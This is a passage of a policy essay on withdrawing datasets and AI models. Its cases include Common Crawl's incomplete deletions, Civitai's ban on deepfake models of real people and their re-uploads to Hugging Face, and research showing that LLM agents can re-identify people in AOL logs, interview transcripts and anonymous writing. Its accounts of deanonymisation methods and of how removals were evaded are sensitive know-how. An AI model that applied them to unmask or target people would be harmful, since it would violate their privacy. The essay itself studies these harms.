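In the Netherlands, taking down a dataset did lead to taking down a model trained on it. BREIN, a Dutch copyright enforcement group, took action against the largest Dutch-language training dataset, which included tens of thousands of pirated books. The person offering the dataset agreed to remove it, Sterling (2024) reported in *Copyright group takes down Dutch language AI dataset*. BREIN's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records that in January 2025 the group also forced GEITje-7B, a language model trained on the dataset, offline, and that it did the same to a second Dutch model soon afterwards. People who had already downloaded GEITje-7B could keep it.

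BREIN could pursue the model only because it knew what data the model had been trained on. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* looked at 1.9 million models on Hugging Face and found that just 7.1 per cent had their training datasets listed in the site's standard labels. For most of the rest, a publisher who retracts a dataset has no simple way to find out whether a model was trained on it.

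### Common Crawl and partial removal

LAION built its list from Common Crawl, an American non-profit that has copied billions of web pages into a free public archive since 2008. Many developers have trained language models on the archive, and news publishers have asked Common Crawl to remove their articles. The *New York Times* asked in July 2023, and the Danish Rights Alliance, a copyright group, asked in July 2024. That December, Common Crawl's lawyer told the Danish group that "approximately 50% of this content has been removed". Other publishers received messages that removal was 50, then 70, then 80 per cent complete.

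In November 2025 Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* that many of the articles were still in the archive. The archive's logs recorded no change to any content file since 2016. According to PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims*, Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta, told Reisner that his organisation was making an earnest effort, but that the file format was meant to be permanent: "You can't delete anything from it." He did not explain where the percentages came from.

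Common Crawl's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025) explains that editing an archive file after publication would break its integrity. The organisation instead leaves unwanted pages out of later crawls and hides the old copies from its search tools. It acknowledges that a page may still be in the archive even if a search finds no copy. Some publishers had relied on that search to check whether their articles were gone, but Common Crawl denied misleading anyone.

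Hiding pages from a search tool stops a casual user from looking up a particular article, but it does much less to stop an AI developer, who can download whole archive files without searching. The publishers had asked for the supply to be cut off, which is the first purpose of a retraction, and this method does little to achieve that.

An announcement by BREIN appears to be evidence on the other side. On the day Reisner's article appeared, BREIN said that Common Crawl had complied with its request concerning two million Dutch news articles. Piracy Monitor's *Netherlands* reported that the articles had been removed from the database. BREIN's annual report says more cautiously that Common Crawl made them "inaccessible", which would also be true if Common Crawl had only hidden them.

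*News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that twenty publishers, including CNN and NBC, joined an April 2026 letter to Common Crawl asking it to do more. In June, a second trade body demanded that Common Crawl delete its members' articles. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) quotes that body's complaint that Common Crawl had sometimes confirmed it was complying, then claimed much later that it couldn't because of the cost of the technical work. If so, the obstacle may be cost more than impossibility. Common Crawl still controls its main archive and could presumably write new files without the disputed pages. But people have already made more than 50 training datasets from the archive, including Google's C4, and those would still contain any disputed pages they had copied.

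Since September 2025, Common Crawl has published a list of every legal opt-out request it has received, because many users of its data did not know about the requests (Common Crawl, 2025). The April letter, summarised in News/Media Alliance's *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content*, asks for a clear warning on the list that unauthorised use of the articles breaches Common Crawl's terms. Developers can already use the list to filter out the articles, but nothing forces them to read it.

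### Deletion and audit

Common Crawl also defends its archive as a historical record, and there is a serious argument against deleting even datasets that have done harm. Peng and colleagues quote Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, two critics of image datasets, who worried about "inaccessible or disappearing datasets". Researchers need to be able to study what was in a dataset that shaped systems affecting people's lives. If the publisher deletes it, researchers may be unable to study it, and the people pictured may never find out that they were included.

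LAION makes a related argument that Thiel could find the abuse images because anyone could inspect LAION-5B. It says a company that trained privately on the same pictures would have faced no such inspection. Knowing Machines' *Models All the Way*, another investigation of LAION-5B, notes that few people have spent time looking at what such datasets contain. The open access these critics relied on also made the dataset's links available to everyone else for more than a year.

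The simplest way to preserve evidence is to leave old versions online. The publisher of *MONET* (2026), a large dataset of captioned images, plans to do this so that other researchers can reproduce earlier results. It will remove disputed items only from the newest version, so a picture that someone asked to have removed may still be available in an earlier version on the same site. Anyone could also compare the versions to see exactly what people wanted removed. LAION avoided this problem by removing many other links as well.

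A publisher can withdraw a dataset and still leave a public explanation. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) recommends that the publisher file a standard report giving the reasons for the withdrawal and what should happen next. The hosting site would keep that report, with the dataset's original description, on a permanent page linked to the identifier that papers cite. Later users of MS-Celeb-1M could have learned from such a page why it was withdrawn and what its terms were. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025), which covers standard tests for comparing models, includes sample withdrawal notices. One is from a test's developers and another is from a governance institution, so an outside body could presumably issue a notice if the developers were no longer maintaining the test.

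That paper deals mainly with tests that are faulty rather than harmful. One of its sample notices, for a set of programming problems, announces in May a withdrawal that takes effect in November, which gives researchers six months to switch tests. With a dataset that exposes people, the same delay would give everyone six months to download a copy, so the publisher should remove the data first and publish the explanation immediately afterwards.

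A record of why a dataset was withdrawn is not enough for an auditor who needs to examine the images. Crawford and Paglen left open how future researchers could get access to such datasets without perpetuating the harm. A restricted archive could keep the withdrawn data for approved users only. This seems best for something like the Duke footage, because an auditor could apply to see it while casual users would have no official download. But storing the data and vetting applicants would cost money, and the archive would be a target for theft. The archive also would not suit images that are illegal to possess. For those, checking hashes through a child-protection organisation is a partial substitute.

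Peng and colleagues argue for "stewardship", meaning that responsibility for a dataset continues after its release and is shared by its creators, its users and conference organisers. One measure is to require authors to check that they have not used a retracted dataset, as some have proposed for retracted papers. This could work quite well for Duke MTMC, because most people who still use it want to publish their results, and a conference can reject their papers. It would not affect a company that trains a recogniser privately, or someone who has copied a gallery of named faces to find a particular person.

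## What happens after a model is withdrawn

Meta tried to limit its first LLaMA language models to researchers who applied for them. It announced the models in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted the weights on a public forum as a torrent. Meta asked sites to take down copies and links, but it had no way to shut down the torrent. The largest model was 130 gigabytes (65 billion weights at two bytes each), and the smallest was about a tenth of that. By the middle of March, volunteers had compressed the smallest model enough to run it on a laptop. In July Meta released its successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download, which left little reason to look for the leaked files.

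In April 2024, a Microsoft research team published the weights of its language model WizardLM-2, then removed them almost at once because it had skipped a required test for toxic output. The team gave a clear reason for the removal, which Microsoft had not done with MS-Celeb-1M. Users had already copied the weights and put them back online, as the model's licence allowed.

Copies survived in both cases, but neither case provides much evidence about harm, because comparable models were soon available to everyone. The evidence is better for image models built to depict real people. Researchers counted these models before the main host banned them, and other researchers looked for copies afterwards.

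### Image models of real people

Civitai is a website where people share image-generating models. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) collected details of every model on the site that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". By the end of 2024 there were 34,439, and people had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 downloads each. Four-fifths were small add-ons that adapt a general image model to a particular subject, and some uploaders said they had needed only 20 photographs of the person.

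The team also hand-labelled 15,349 models from two popular families on Civitai and Hugging Face. Of these, 2,083 depicted identifiable people, 96 per cent of whom were women. Only 197 of the 2,083 were on Hugging Face.

For ethical reasons the researchers never ran the models, so they judged each model's purpose from its name, tags and description. About 15 per cent of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", though uploaders had a motive to hide sexual purposes that broke the site's rules. Not all the subjects were celebrities, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Download counts are a poor measure of abuse, because one person may never use a model they download while another may make thousands of images with it.

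### The ban and the copies

Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025. It cited new laws and pressure from payment companies, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. The Oxford team added a note to *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*, its summary of the study, welcoming the news that all the models it had analysed would be removed.

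Civitai gave uploaders "a short period of time" before it deleted the files, and some users made copies during that time. In July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that more than 5,000 of the banned models were back online. They had generic names such as "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name would not find them. The reporter identified them using a list of deleted models and their file hashes from the Zurich researchers Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, who found that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. Roughly a tenth of the deleted models had therefore appeared on Hugging Face within about two months.

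It was unclear whether Hugging Face's rules allowed the re-uploaded models. Hawkins and colleagues thought models of identifiable people probably broke its ban on content published without the consent of those represented. 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly forbade copying a real person's likeness, and noted that two of the models depicted Vladimir Putin, whom someone might want to mock. Hugging Face did not answer its questions. The policy is clearer on explicitly pornographic models. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of female celebrities' likenesses offered for making pornography, in breach of the policy.

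Many copies of withdrawn models were still available in 2026. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026; unrelated to the image dataset of the same name) surveyed eight model-sharing sites. It found 23,947 models advertised for uses, mostly sexual, that major sites prohibit or restrict, and 935 of these models depicted real people. One site is an archive that links to copies held elsewhere. It listed 997 models that Civitai had removed, about 12 per cent of the prohibited models the survey found there. The archive relied heavily on Hugging Face for storage, linking to 3,820 files in 942 repositories. Four-fifths of those repositories had no description or an empty one, which makes them hard for moderators to notice.

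Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, followed links that users of an anonymous forum shared early in 2026. Nearly all the sexual models they found were on a single archive, and 63 per cent of the models there had been deleted from their original site at least once. The researchers started from links that still worked, so they could not count models that had disappeared completely, and the figure does not show what share of deleted models survive. The 12 per cent figure has the same limitation.

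### What removal changed

The ban made particular models harder to find. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) covers 282,154 posts on an anonymous forum between June and November 2025. In July, one user complained that he could not find models of two women, and said that people now had to make new ones privately. Others exchanged files through torrents and temporary file hosts. The forum's guides linked to 156 models of 141 women, but many of the guides had gone offline by the time the researchers submitted their paper.

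Mentions of models and other resources on the forum rose briefly in July and August, which Medeiros and colleagues suggest may be a result of the Civitai ban. Their data begin in June, after the ban, so they can't show how much sharing there was before it. A better comparison is the closure of a large site for sexual deepfakes in May 2025, just after the US House of Representatives passed a bill against publishing such images. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) used the trend in other kinds of pornography on three remaining sites to estimate how much deepfake activity to expect there. Actual activity was higher on all three, though on one the rise had begun before the closure. The Civitai ban came later the same month, so some of the displaced users may have come from Civitai.

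Money mattered more to the host than to the people who made the models. The Oxford team estimated that tips on all the "Celebrity" models came to only about $1,500. Civitai depended on card payments, and it lost its card processor the same month, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. Payment companies could therefore put pressure on Civitai that they can't put on someone sharing a torrent for free. Sellers can also take payment elsewhere. Wang and colleagues traced one group, working mainly on pornography and fictional characters, that advertised 914 completed commissions.

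The ban also cut off the largest known outlet for new models of this kind. Users had uploaded almost 2,400 "Celebrity" models to Civitai in December 2024 alone. It isn't known how many people now make them each month for private use or for smaller sites. *Monet* reports that new rule-breaking uploads to Civitai barely fell after the site tightened its rules in April 2025, from 451 that month to 446 in May. These figures are weak evidence of the later ban's effect, because the April rules did not yet ban models of real people. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, the April rules banned material such as depictions of incest and self-harm, while content showing real people was only demonetised and made harder to find.

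Civitai also sells image generation on its own computers, which suits people who can't run a model at home. Once a model is deleted from the site, no one can run it there, even if they have a copy. But other companies still offer hosted use, and Wang and colleagues found 3,930 entries for prohibited models of all kinds in the catalogues of two of them.

Hugging Face also hosts working demonstrations of models, which anyone can use in a web browser. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) audited these demonstrations for AI Forensics, a European research group, in *Unmoderated by Design*. They asked nine models behind the site's most prominent image editors to undress a computer-generated person, and seven did. They also had a language model check the code of popular demonstrations that produce images or video. The check found screening of the output in 3 per cent of them and screening of the requests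 in none.

The auditors then set up their own image-editing demonstrations, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. The demonstrations received 1,081 different requests in a week, and 73 per cent were sexual. Most of the sexual requests were to undress or sexualise the person in the photograph, almost always a woman, and 6.7 per cent of them targeted a minor. People who try a free image editor are not typical of Hugging Face's users, and the auditors could not tell how many of the photographs showed real people. Only 3.6 per cent of the requests involved anyone recognisable.

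In July 2026 Senator Margaret Hassan wrote to Hugging Face through the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) to ask how many such tools it had removed. She noted that the company had reportedly admitted a "gap" in developers' safeguards, but had said that filtering requests or scanning results across the whole site would not be technically possible. Even if that is right, Hugging Face can shut down individual demonstrations, because they run on its own machines.

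### A model of one person

A small model trained on one woman's photographs is hard to classify. It adjusts a general image model, whose weights are arranged in large tables called matrices. Training leaves a matrix W fixed and learns two much thinner matrices, B and A, so that the adapted model uses W + BA. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers, while a B with 16 columns and an A with 16 rows contain only 32,000 between them. The add-on file stores only B and A, so it is small but doesn't work without the general model.

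The file is a capability, since its holder can make any number of new pictures of the woman, but it is also a record about her. It usually has her name on it and stores enough information for the general model to reproduce her face. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, found that such files can also contain details recorded during training, such as which software labelled the photographs. Wang and colleagues identified 16 models of particular online creators that were described as trained on pictures from the subjects' social media accounts.

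The add-on affects the woman it depicts much as an entry in a face gallery would. She did not choose to be included, and she can't change her face. Newer or better models of other people don't protect her, nor do the thousands of similar files already online. The usual marginal-risk argument, that equivalent models are already available, therefore holds only if one of those models depicts the same woman.

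Unlike a leaked medical record, though, the file may not reveal anything secret. Her face may already be all over the internet, and most of the harm comes when someone uses the model to make and share images. Deleting every copy of the file would prevent some of that harm, but anyone with enough photographs of her could train another model. They may not even have to train one, because newer methods can work from a single photograph. Cui and colleagues think this helps explain why 56 per cent of the sexual fakes they collected showed people who were not celebrities. In earlier research almost all the targets were famous, partly because famous people have so many photographs online.

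A ban on models of named people is still useful because it removes the most convenient way to target the women they depict and shows that the host does not accept such targeting. But it does not cover general image editors, which are the kind of system the EU's new ban on nudification apps is aimed at.

### Withdrawing models and withdrawing datasets

Models aren't consistently larger or smaller than datasets. The largest LLaMA took up far less space than The Pile, but many datasets are smaller than either, and a model add-on for generating images of one person is smaller than most photograph collections. Small files are easier to save in a hurry, which helps explain how volunteers copied thousands of models before Civitai deleted them.

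The number of hosts matters more. Duke's original footage seems to have disappeared from the internet after its publisher withdrew it, while MS-Celeb-1M stayed on two archive sites. The banned image models are spread across hundreds of repositories, but a large share of those are on Hugging Face, where Wang and colleagues traced the archived files to 424 accounts. That one company could therefore remove thousands of copies fairly quickly, though it could do much less about the torrents.

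To act on copies of a withdrawn model, a host would have to recognise them. A hash identifies exact copies of datasets and models equally well, and 404 Media's reporter showed that the method works on a large scale. Wang and colleagues propose that hosts share the hashes of models they have removed. Altered datasets are easier to recognise than altered models. If someone crops a face dataset and renames it, a moderator can still open it and look at the pictures. Compressing a model or merging it with another changes the hash, and the new weights look like any other list of numbers. The moderator would have to run the model and have some idea of whose face to ask for. Hugging Face hosts more than 2.9 million models, so it can't check them all this way.

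Derivatives outlast the withdrawal of both datasets and models, but an add-on still needs its general model, while a cropped version of the Duke footage works without the original. Three families of general models account for nearly three-quarters of the prohibited models in *Monet*. Withdrawing those three families would disable most of the add-ons only if no copies remained. People have downloaded popular general models millions of times, mostly for legitimate purposes, and anyone who already uses an add-on has the general model as well.

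Newer versions also replace old models more readily than old datasets. Researchers who need scores comparable with older work would still use the Duke footage even if a better dataset existed. Most people who use a model want the best results, so they abandon an old one when something better appears. Llama 2 did more than Meta's takedown requests to make the leaked LLaMA weights irrelevant. With the image models, the replacement is worse for potential victims because it needs fewer photographs.

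## How long each release stays dangerous

Llama 2 made the leaked LLaMA weights irrelevant within months, but a person whose face is in a gallery will not get a new one. A dataset that does little harm in any one year might therefore do more in the end than a model that is dangerous at first. The argument has four premises:

1. Some records, such as faces and genomes, describe a person for life.
2. People can't replace what these records describe, as they could replace a password.
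3. The tools for exploiting records keep improving, so an unchanged file becomes more dangerous.
4. Better models soon overtake an old one, so the old one adds less and less to the risk.

Narayanan, Huey and Felten (2015) argued for the third premise. They said that released data becomes more vulnerable to re-identification as methods improve and other datasets become public. Re-identification means working out whom a record describes after its publisher has removed the names. They made an exception for data released with mathematically provable protection, but called the chance of a future privacy violation "essentially unknowable" for all other data.

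### A worked sum

In an invented example, a model does 10 units of harm in its first year, and each year after that it does half as much as the year before. Its total harm is 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20 units. A dataset that does 1 unit of harm a year for 50 years does 50 units in total.

The dataset does more harm than the model every year from the fifth onwards, but its total harm takes about 20 years to match the model's. Someone who compared the two releases after three years would find 17.5 units of harm from the model and 3 from the dataset, and might conclude that the dataset was safe.

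The answer depends on the starting figures and on the dataset's harm staying steady while the model's fades. If, in its first year, the model helped someone cause a single disaster that did 1,000 units of harm, the dataset's total harm would never reach the model's.

### How few details identify someone

Publishers have often defended de-identified data by saying that nobody can be sure a match is right. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) illustrates this with an imaginary insurer that publishes the records of 1,000 of its 100,000 Californian customers. An employer finds one record with the same birth date, sex and postcode as an employee. The insurer can reply that the record may belong to one of its 99,000 other customers.

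Rocher and colleagues worked out how to estimate the chance that such a match is correct. Let p be the probability that a random person has exactly these details, and n the size of the population. The chance that nobody else shares them is (1 − p)^(n − 1). Each added detail makes p smaller and brings this chance closer to 1. Even if two other people share the details, the match has a one in three chance of being right. Because p is hard to estimate from a small sample, the team built a statistical model of how details such as age and marital status go together.

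Rocher and colleagues applied their method to a case from the 1990s, when the researcher Latanya Sweeney used a postcode, birth date and sex to pick out the medical records of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts. They put the chance that Weld was the only person with those details at 58 per cent, and the chance that Sweeney had the right man at 77 per cent. The second figure would have been 99.8 per cent if the records had also given his number of children. They estimated that 99.98 per cent of people in Massachusetts would be unique on 15 demographic details.

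That figure measures only how distinctive people are. To find someone, an attacker would still have to know the 15 details about them. Friends, employers and former partners may know many of these, and at least one volunteer in UK Biobank, a large British health study, has proved identifiable from such details. A stranger would have to look the details up, which used to take skill and time.

### Old records and new tools

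In 2006 AOL released its users' search histories without their names. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave 40 of these histories to an agent, a language model that can search the web and act on what it finds. They had excluded histories in which users revealed their identities, for example by searching for their own names. The agent still named 10 people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence.

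The result shows that a release can expose new people twenty years later. It doesn't mean that a quarter of all AOL users are identifiable, because the team chose histories that kept mentioning the same places, jobs or interests. Once someone is identified, any searches in their history about illness, debt or family crises are attached to their name.

Ko and colleagues also reused the Netflix Prize data, a set of film ratings that researchers had re-identified in 2008. The task was to match a few slightly altered ratings to one of 1,000 anonymous users. Given two ratings, OpenAI's GPT-5 found the right user 79.2 per cent of the time, against 56.0 per cent for the 2008 method. With eight ratings, the figures were 99.0 and 98.3 per cent. Another model, Claude 4.5, did slightly worse than the 2008 method when given two ratings.

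Better tools therefore added little accuracy where the old method already worked. The larger change was that the task required less expertise. The 2008 method needed experts to design a program for that kind of data, whereas the agents worked from general instructions in plain English.

### The Anthropic interviews

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about how they use AI, after removing some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the 125 interviews with scientists. Twenty-four of them mentioned published work, and Li matched six of these to specific publications. Some of the publications were theses with a single author, which identified the interviewee.

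Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried to identify 33 of the scientists and judged that they had succeeded with nine. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches, or 3.4 per cent. The earlier rates were much higher because those researchers picked scientists who had talked about their past research. Nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the true names, so all three counts depend on the researchers' judgement of how well a person fits an interview.

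The danger can grow even if the tools don't improve. In one of Li's near misses, the scientist described a project that was probably still awaiting publication. Li found earlier papers by what looked like the same team, but none about this project. Once the paper comes out, anyone who goes back to the interview may be able to identify the scientist.

Li told Anthropic about the problem within a day of the release and suggested taking the dataset down, at least temporarily. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the public release of their transcripts and that its redactions were "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the consent in the dataset's description but had done nothing more by early January. Consent matters because adults may choose to speak publicly. But the interviewer had also told participants in the general workforce group that their words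 would not be "personally attributed" to them, and few people in 2025 could have judged what someone might use software to infer from an interview years later.

Wen and Li created 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had described themselves on Reddit, so that they could check the systems' answers. The five best systems each named the right person in 47 to 48 per cent of the interviews. The researchers then tested defences on 143 interviews that at least one system had already identified. After standard software had masked names and places, at least one system still identified the person in 85.3 per cent of them, since a job, a project and a span of years can identify someone without any names.

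From the unmasked versions of those 143 interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini (April 2025) identified 42 per cent of the people, and GPT-5.6 Terra (July 2026) identified 95 per cent. Wen and Li call this a qualitative shift within roughly a year. The comparison may exaggerate the pace of improvement, because GPT-4.1 Mini was a small, cheap model even when it was new.

### Recognising writers

Many people write online under invented names. Lermen and colleagues took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and asked an AI agent to identify them. It correctly named 67 per cent of the users, and 90 per cent of the names it gave were right. People trying to hide are probably more careful than people who link to their LinkedIn profiles, so the method would identify fewer of them.

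The team also split Reddit users' comment histories into an earlier and a later part, separated by a year. Their system had to match each earlier part to the right one among 10,000 later parts. When the researchers set it so that 99 per cent of the matches it made were right, it correctly matched about a third of users. A person's habits and interests evidently remain recognisable for at least a year.

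The newest models can sometimes name a writer without searching for anything. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, using 15,136 anonymous reviews that researchers had written for a 2020 machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their authors' identities had ever been public. Given a single review, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right author 55 per cent of the time, and its predecessor Claude Opus 5.5, less than two months older, did so 49 per cent of the time. On recent Reddit comments, the newer model named 31 per cent of the usernames and the older one 17 per cent.

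Identification depended heavily on how much the writer had published. Fable 5.2 identified 69 per cent of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, but only 2 per cent of comments by people who had never posted there in that time. It named none of the conference reviewers it had rated as completely unfamiliar. The journalist Kelsey Piper described the same limit in April in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. An earlier Claude model recognised her from unpublished writing, but could not identify people who had published little under their real names. In Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026), a reporter repeated her test successfully with a passage from his own 2019 book, but this is weaker evidence because the model may have been trained on the book.

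These results strongly support the premise that tools improve. In 2020, a conference that leaked its reviews but not its list of reviewers could have truthfully told the reviewers that most of them were still anonymous, but it couldn't now. In the invented example, if better tools made the dataset 5 per cent more harmful each year, it would catch up with the model in year 15 and cause a total of about 209 units of harm after 50 years.

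Growth of that kind can't continue indefinitely, because a dataset contains a limited number of people. Once someone has matched a record to a name, a better tool adds nothing to that identification, but the identification remains even if every tool that could have made it disappears.

### Records that go stale

Face photographs in a dataset may not stay useful for a lifetime, because adult faces slowly change. *Longitudinal Study of Facial Biometrics at the BEZ* (2025) compared photographs of the same people and found that match scores fell slightly as the time between photographs grew, at a rate that varied between recognisers. It recommends that operators take new photographs periodically. Someone who has stolen a set of photographs can't do that, but so far improvements in recognisers have raised the accuracy of matching against old photographs more than ageing has lowered it.

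Young children are much harder to match. In *Evaluating Deep Learning-Based Face Recognition for Infants and Toddlers* (2026), the best recogniser accepted only 47.55 per cent of true matches between a child's first and second sessions, at a setting that wrongly accepted one in a thousand false matches. Short-term ageing added little difficulty, so the main problem seems to be that recognisers perform poorly on very young faces. Lighting, pose and expression may also explain poor results, according to *Longitudinal Evaluation of Child Face Recognition and the Impact of Underlying Age* (2024), which covered gaps of up to eight years. A baby's photograph may therefore be little use for recognising the adult, unless someone also has pictures from the years between.

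Records of behaviour can lose their value much faster, because people move house, change jobs and find new shops. *Expanding the attack surface* used people's later movements to pick them out of an earlier location dataset, and found that accuracy fell by about 0.93 percentage points for each extra week between the two. Patterns of contact last longer. *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time* (Creţu, Monti and colleagues, 2022) correctly identified 52 per cent of people in a mobile phone dataset of more than 40,000 people, using only who had been in touch with whom.

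A genome doesn't become outdated, but one released without a name can be hard to link to a person. *Re-identification of individuals in genomic datasets using public face images* tested whether an attacker could match genomes to photographs by predicting visible traits from the photographs, and found the average risk low. Success was still fairly low when the researchers used people's actual traits, so software that predicts traits from faces more accurately would not help much. Attackers have other methods, though, such as finding relatives who have put their own DNA on genealogy sites.

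How long a record can identify someone is also different from how long it can hurt them. A ten-year-old list of someone's movements is a poor guide to where they live now, but it may still show that they visited an abortion clinic. Other details, such as the salary from a job the person left long ago, stop mattering. If the harm from the invented dataset started at 1 unit a year and halved every ten years, it would total only about 14 units after 50 years and never reach the model's 20. The lifetime argument works for named faces and genomes, and lasting secrets, but not for personal data in general.

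### Models that stay useful

Newer models soon overtake an old one, which lowers its marginal risk but not its absolute power, and it is still good enough for some tasks, such as making fake sexual images. If the hypothetical model's yearly harm never fell below 1 unit, its total harm after 50 years would be about 65 units, more than the dataset's 50.

Most of those 65 units might have happened anyway, because the same people would have used a different model. The same test should apply to the dataset. If another company leaks the same people's addresses a year later, the first leak adds less harm from then on. The asymmetry between the dataset and the model is strongest when nobody else holds the records, as with a private medical file.

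An old open-weight model can also keep its advantage if companies block their newer models from doing the same task. That hasn't happened with identifying who wrote a text. Desai and colleagues found that Anthropic's models refused fewer than 2 per cent of these requests. If companies did tighten their rules, people could still use models they had already downloaded. Two of the five best systems in Wen and Li's tests ran on open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash.

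This makes it hard to total the harm from each release separately. The AOL histories would be much less dangerous if no model could interpret them, and the model could not have exposed those ten people if AOL had never published the histories. Attributing the full harm to both releases would count it twice.

### Labeled Faces in the Wild

Sometimes a dataset causes concern only long after its release, and for reasons that have little to do with identifying the people in it. Researchers released Labeled Faces in the Wild in 2007 to test whether software could tell if two news photographs showed the same person. By 2010 the best reported accuracy on the easiest version of the test was 84.5 per cent, too low for most practical uses, but by 2021 it had reached 99.9 per cent.

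As the software improved, companies began using the test to promote their products. Peng and colleagues checked archived copies of the dataset's website and found that 3 of the 38 results added before 2014 came from commercial systems, compared with 41 of the 49 added after 2016. A high score could mislead buyers, because the photographs included too few people from many demographic groups to show whether a product worked well for them. In 2019, twelve years after the release, the website gained a disclaimer saying that nobody should use the test to conclude that a system was suitable for commercial purposes. The disclaimer had no legal force, because the dataset had never had a licence.

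Attitudes had changed as well as technology. The creators had presented the dataset as diverse, and it was more diverse than earlier collections photographed in laboratories. By 2019 other research had shown that face recognition worked less well for some groups, and the same photographs no longer looked diverse enough. But a delay doesn't always mean that standards have changed. Critics drew wide attention to racist and misogynistic labels in ImageNet only about ten years after its release, because few people had examined them before. Peng and colleagues think people would have found those labels offensive from the start.

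The history of Labeled Faces in the Wild supports the claim that a publisher can't foresee every danger on release day. It is weaker evidence that datasets outlast models. The best systems score 99.9 per cent on the dataset's test, so the test is barely useful for comparing them and has become outdated, much as models do. But the dataset still contains thousands of people's names and faces.

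## Turning data into models and models back into data

Developers can train models on a released dataset, as they did with MS-Celeb-1M, and researchers have recovered training data from finished models. Even so, publishing either file does not amount to publishing both. Training a model can be expensive, although it gives the developer the whole capability. Recovering data from a model is fairly cheap but usually yields only a small part of the training data.

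### From data to a model

To turn a dataset into a model, someone needs computing power, the skill to run the training and usually a base model, which is a general model they can train further on the new data. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) reports that the most competitive AI systems start from models trained on enormous amounts of general text, images or genetic sequences. It also says that many researchers lack the data, computing power and education to build biological models.

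Most of the training has often already been done in the base model, so an add-on for making pictures of one woman may need only 20 photographs. When a developer releases a general model's weights, many existing datasets become easier to turn into specialised models, including some that were previously too small to be much use.

Training a model from scratch to a given capability is also taking less computation over time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single capability scale using their scores on 38 tests. They described each model's capability as C = k log F + b, where F is the computation used in training, k is how much extra computation helps, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Their central estimates, Δb = 0.297 and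 k = 0.168, give a factor of about 6.

That estimate is very uncertain. The value of k came from three families of Meta's Llama models, and the yearly factor could be from 1 (no improvement) to 50, depending on the family. Also, b covers everything except the amount of computation, so it presumably includes better training data. Someone training on an old leaked dataset would miss that part of the gain.

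Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who gives a lower figure, with the cost of training falling by a factor of about 2.5 each year. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computing to train its language model GPT-2 in 2019. In January 2026 Karpathy trained a model that scored slightly higher for about $73, in three hours on one eight-chip machine. His figure covers only one small model, but it is based on actual training costs rather than a statistical estimate.

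These rates lead to very different costs after a few years. Training the Llama 2 family cost about $6 million in 2023. Matching it three years later would cost about $380,000 at Karpathy's rate, or about $28,000 at Ho's central rate if the price of chip time did not change. At the two ends of Ho's range, it would cost $6 million or $48, so no single figure is reliable enough to plan around.

Llama 2 is free to download, so nobody needs to spend even $28,000 to imitate it. Falling training costs matter more for a dataset that can be used to train a skill no public model has. If a developer publishes such a dataset but keeps the model's weights private, this may only delay others from getting a similar model, since each year more people can afford to train one.

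### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

Recovering training data from a model depends on memorisation. Lemley and Cooper (2026) explain in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that a language model has memorised a passage when training has made it give that passage a far higher probability than other plausible text. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce what it has memorised.

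Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data, even if the attacker can't recover the record itself. Shokri and colleagues studied such attacks in 2017. These attacks can be harmful when everyone in the dataset has something in common. If a model was trained on the records of an HIV clinic, learning that a man's record was among them reveals that he was a patient there.

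A successful extraction also shows that the passage was in the training data, because a model can't memorise text it wasn't trained on. A failed extraction proves much less, since the model may not have memorised the passage or the test may have missed it.

### How much text researchers have recovered

Carlini and colleagues extracted training text from language models in 2021 and training images from image generators in 2023. Early estimates of how much training text models memorise ranged from 0.1 to 10 per cent. Lemley and Cooper warn against treating these as general figures, because each depended on a particular model, dataset and test.

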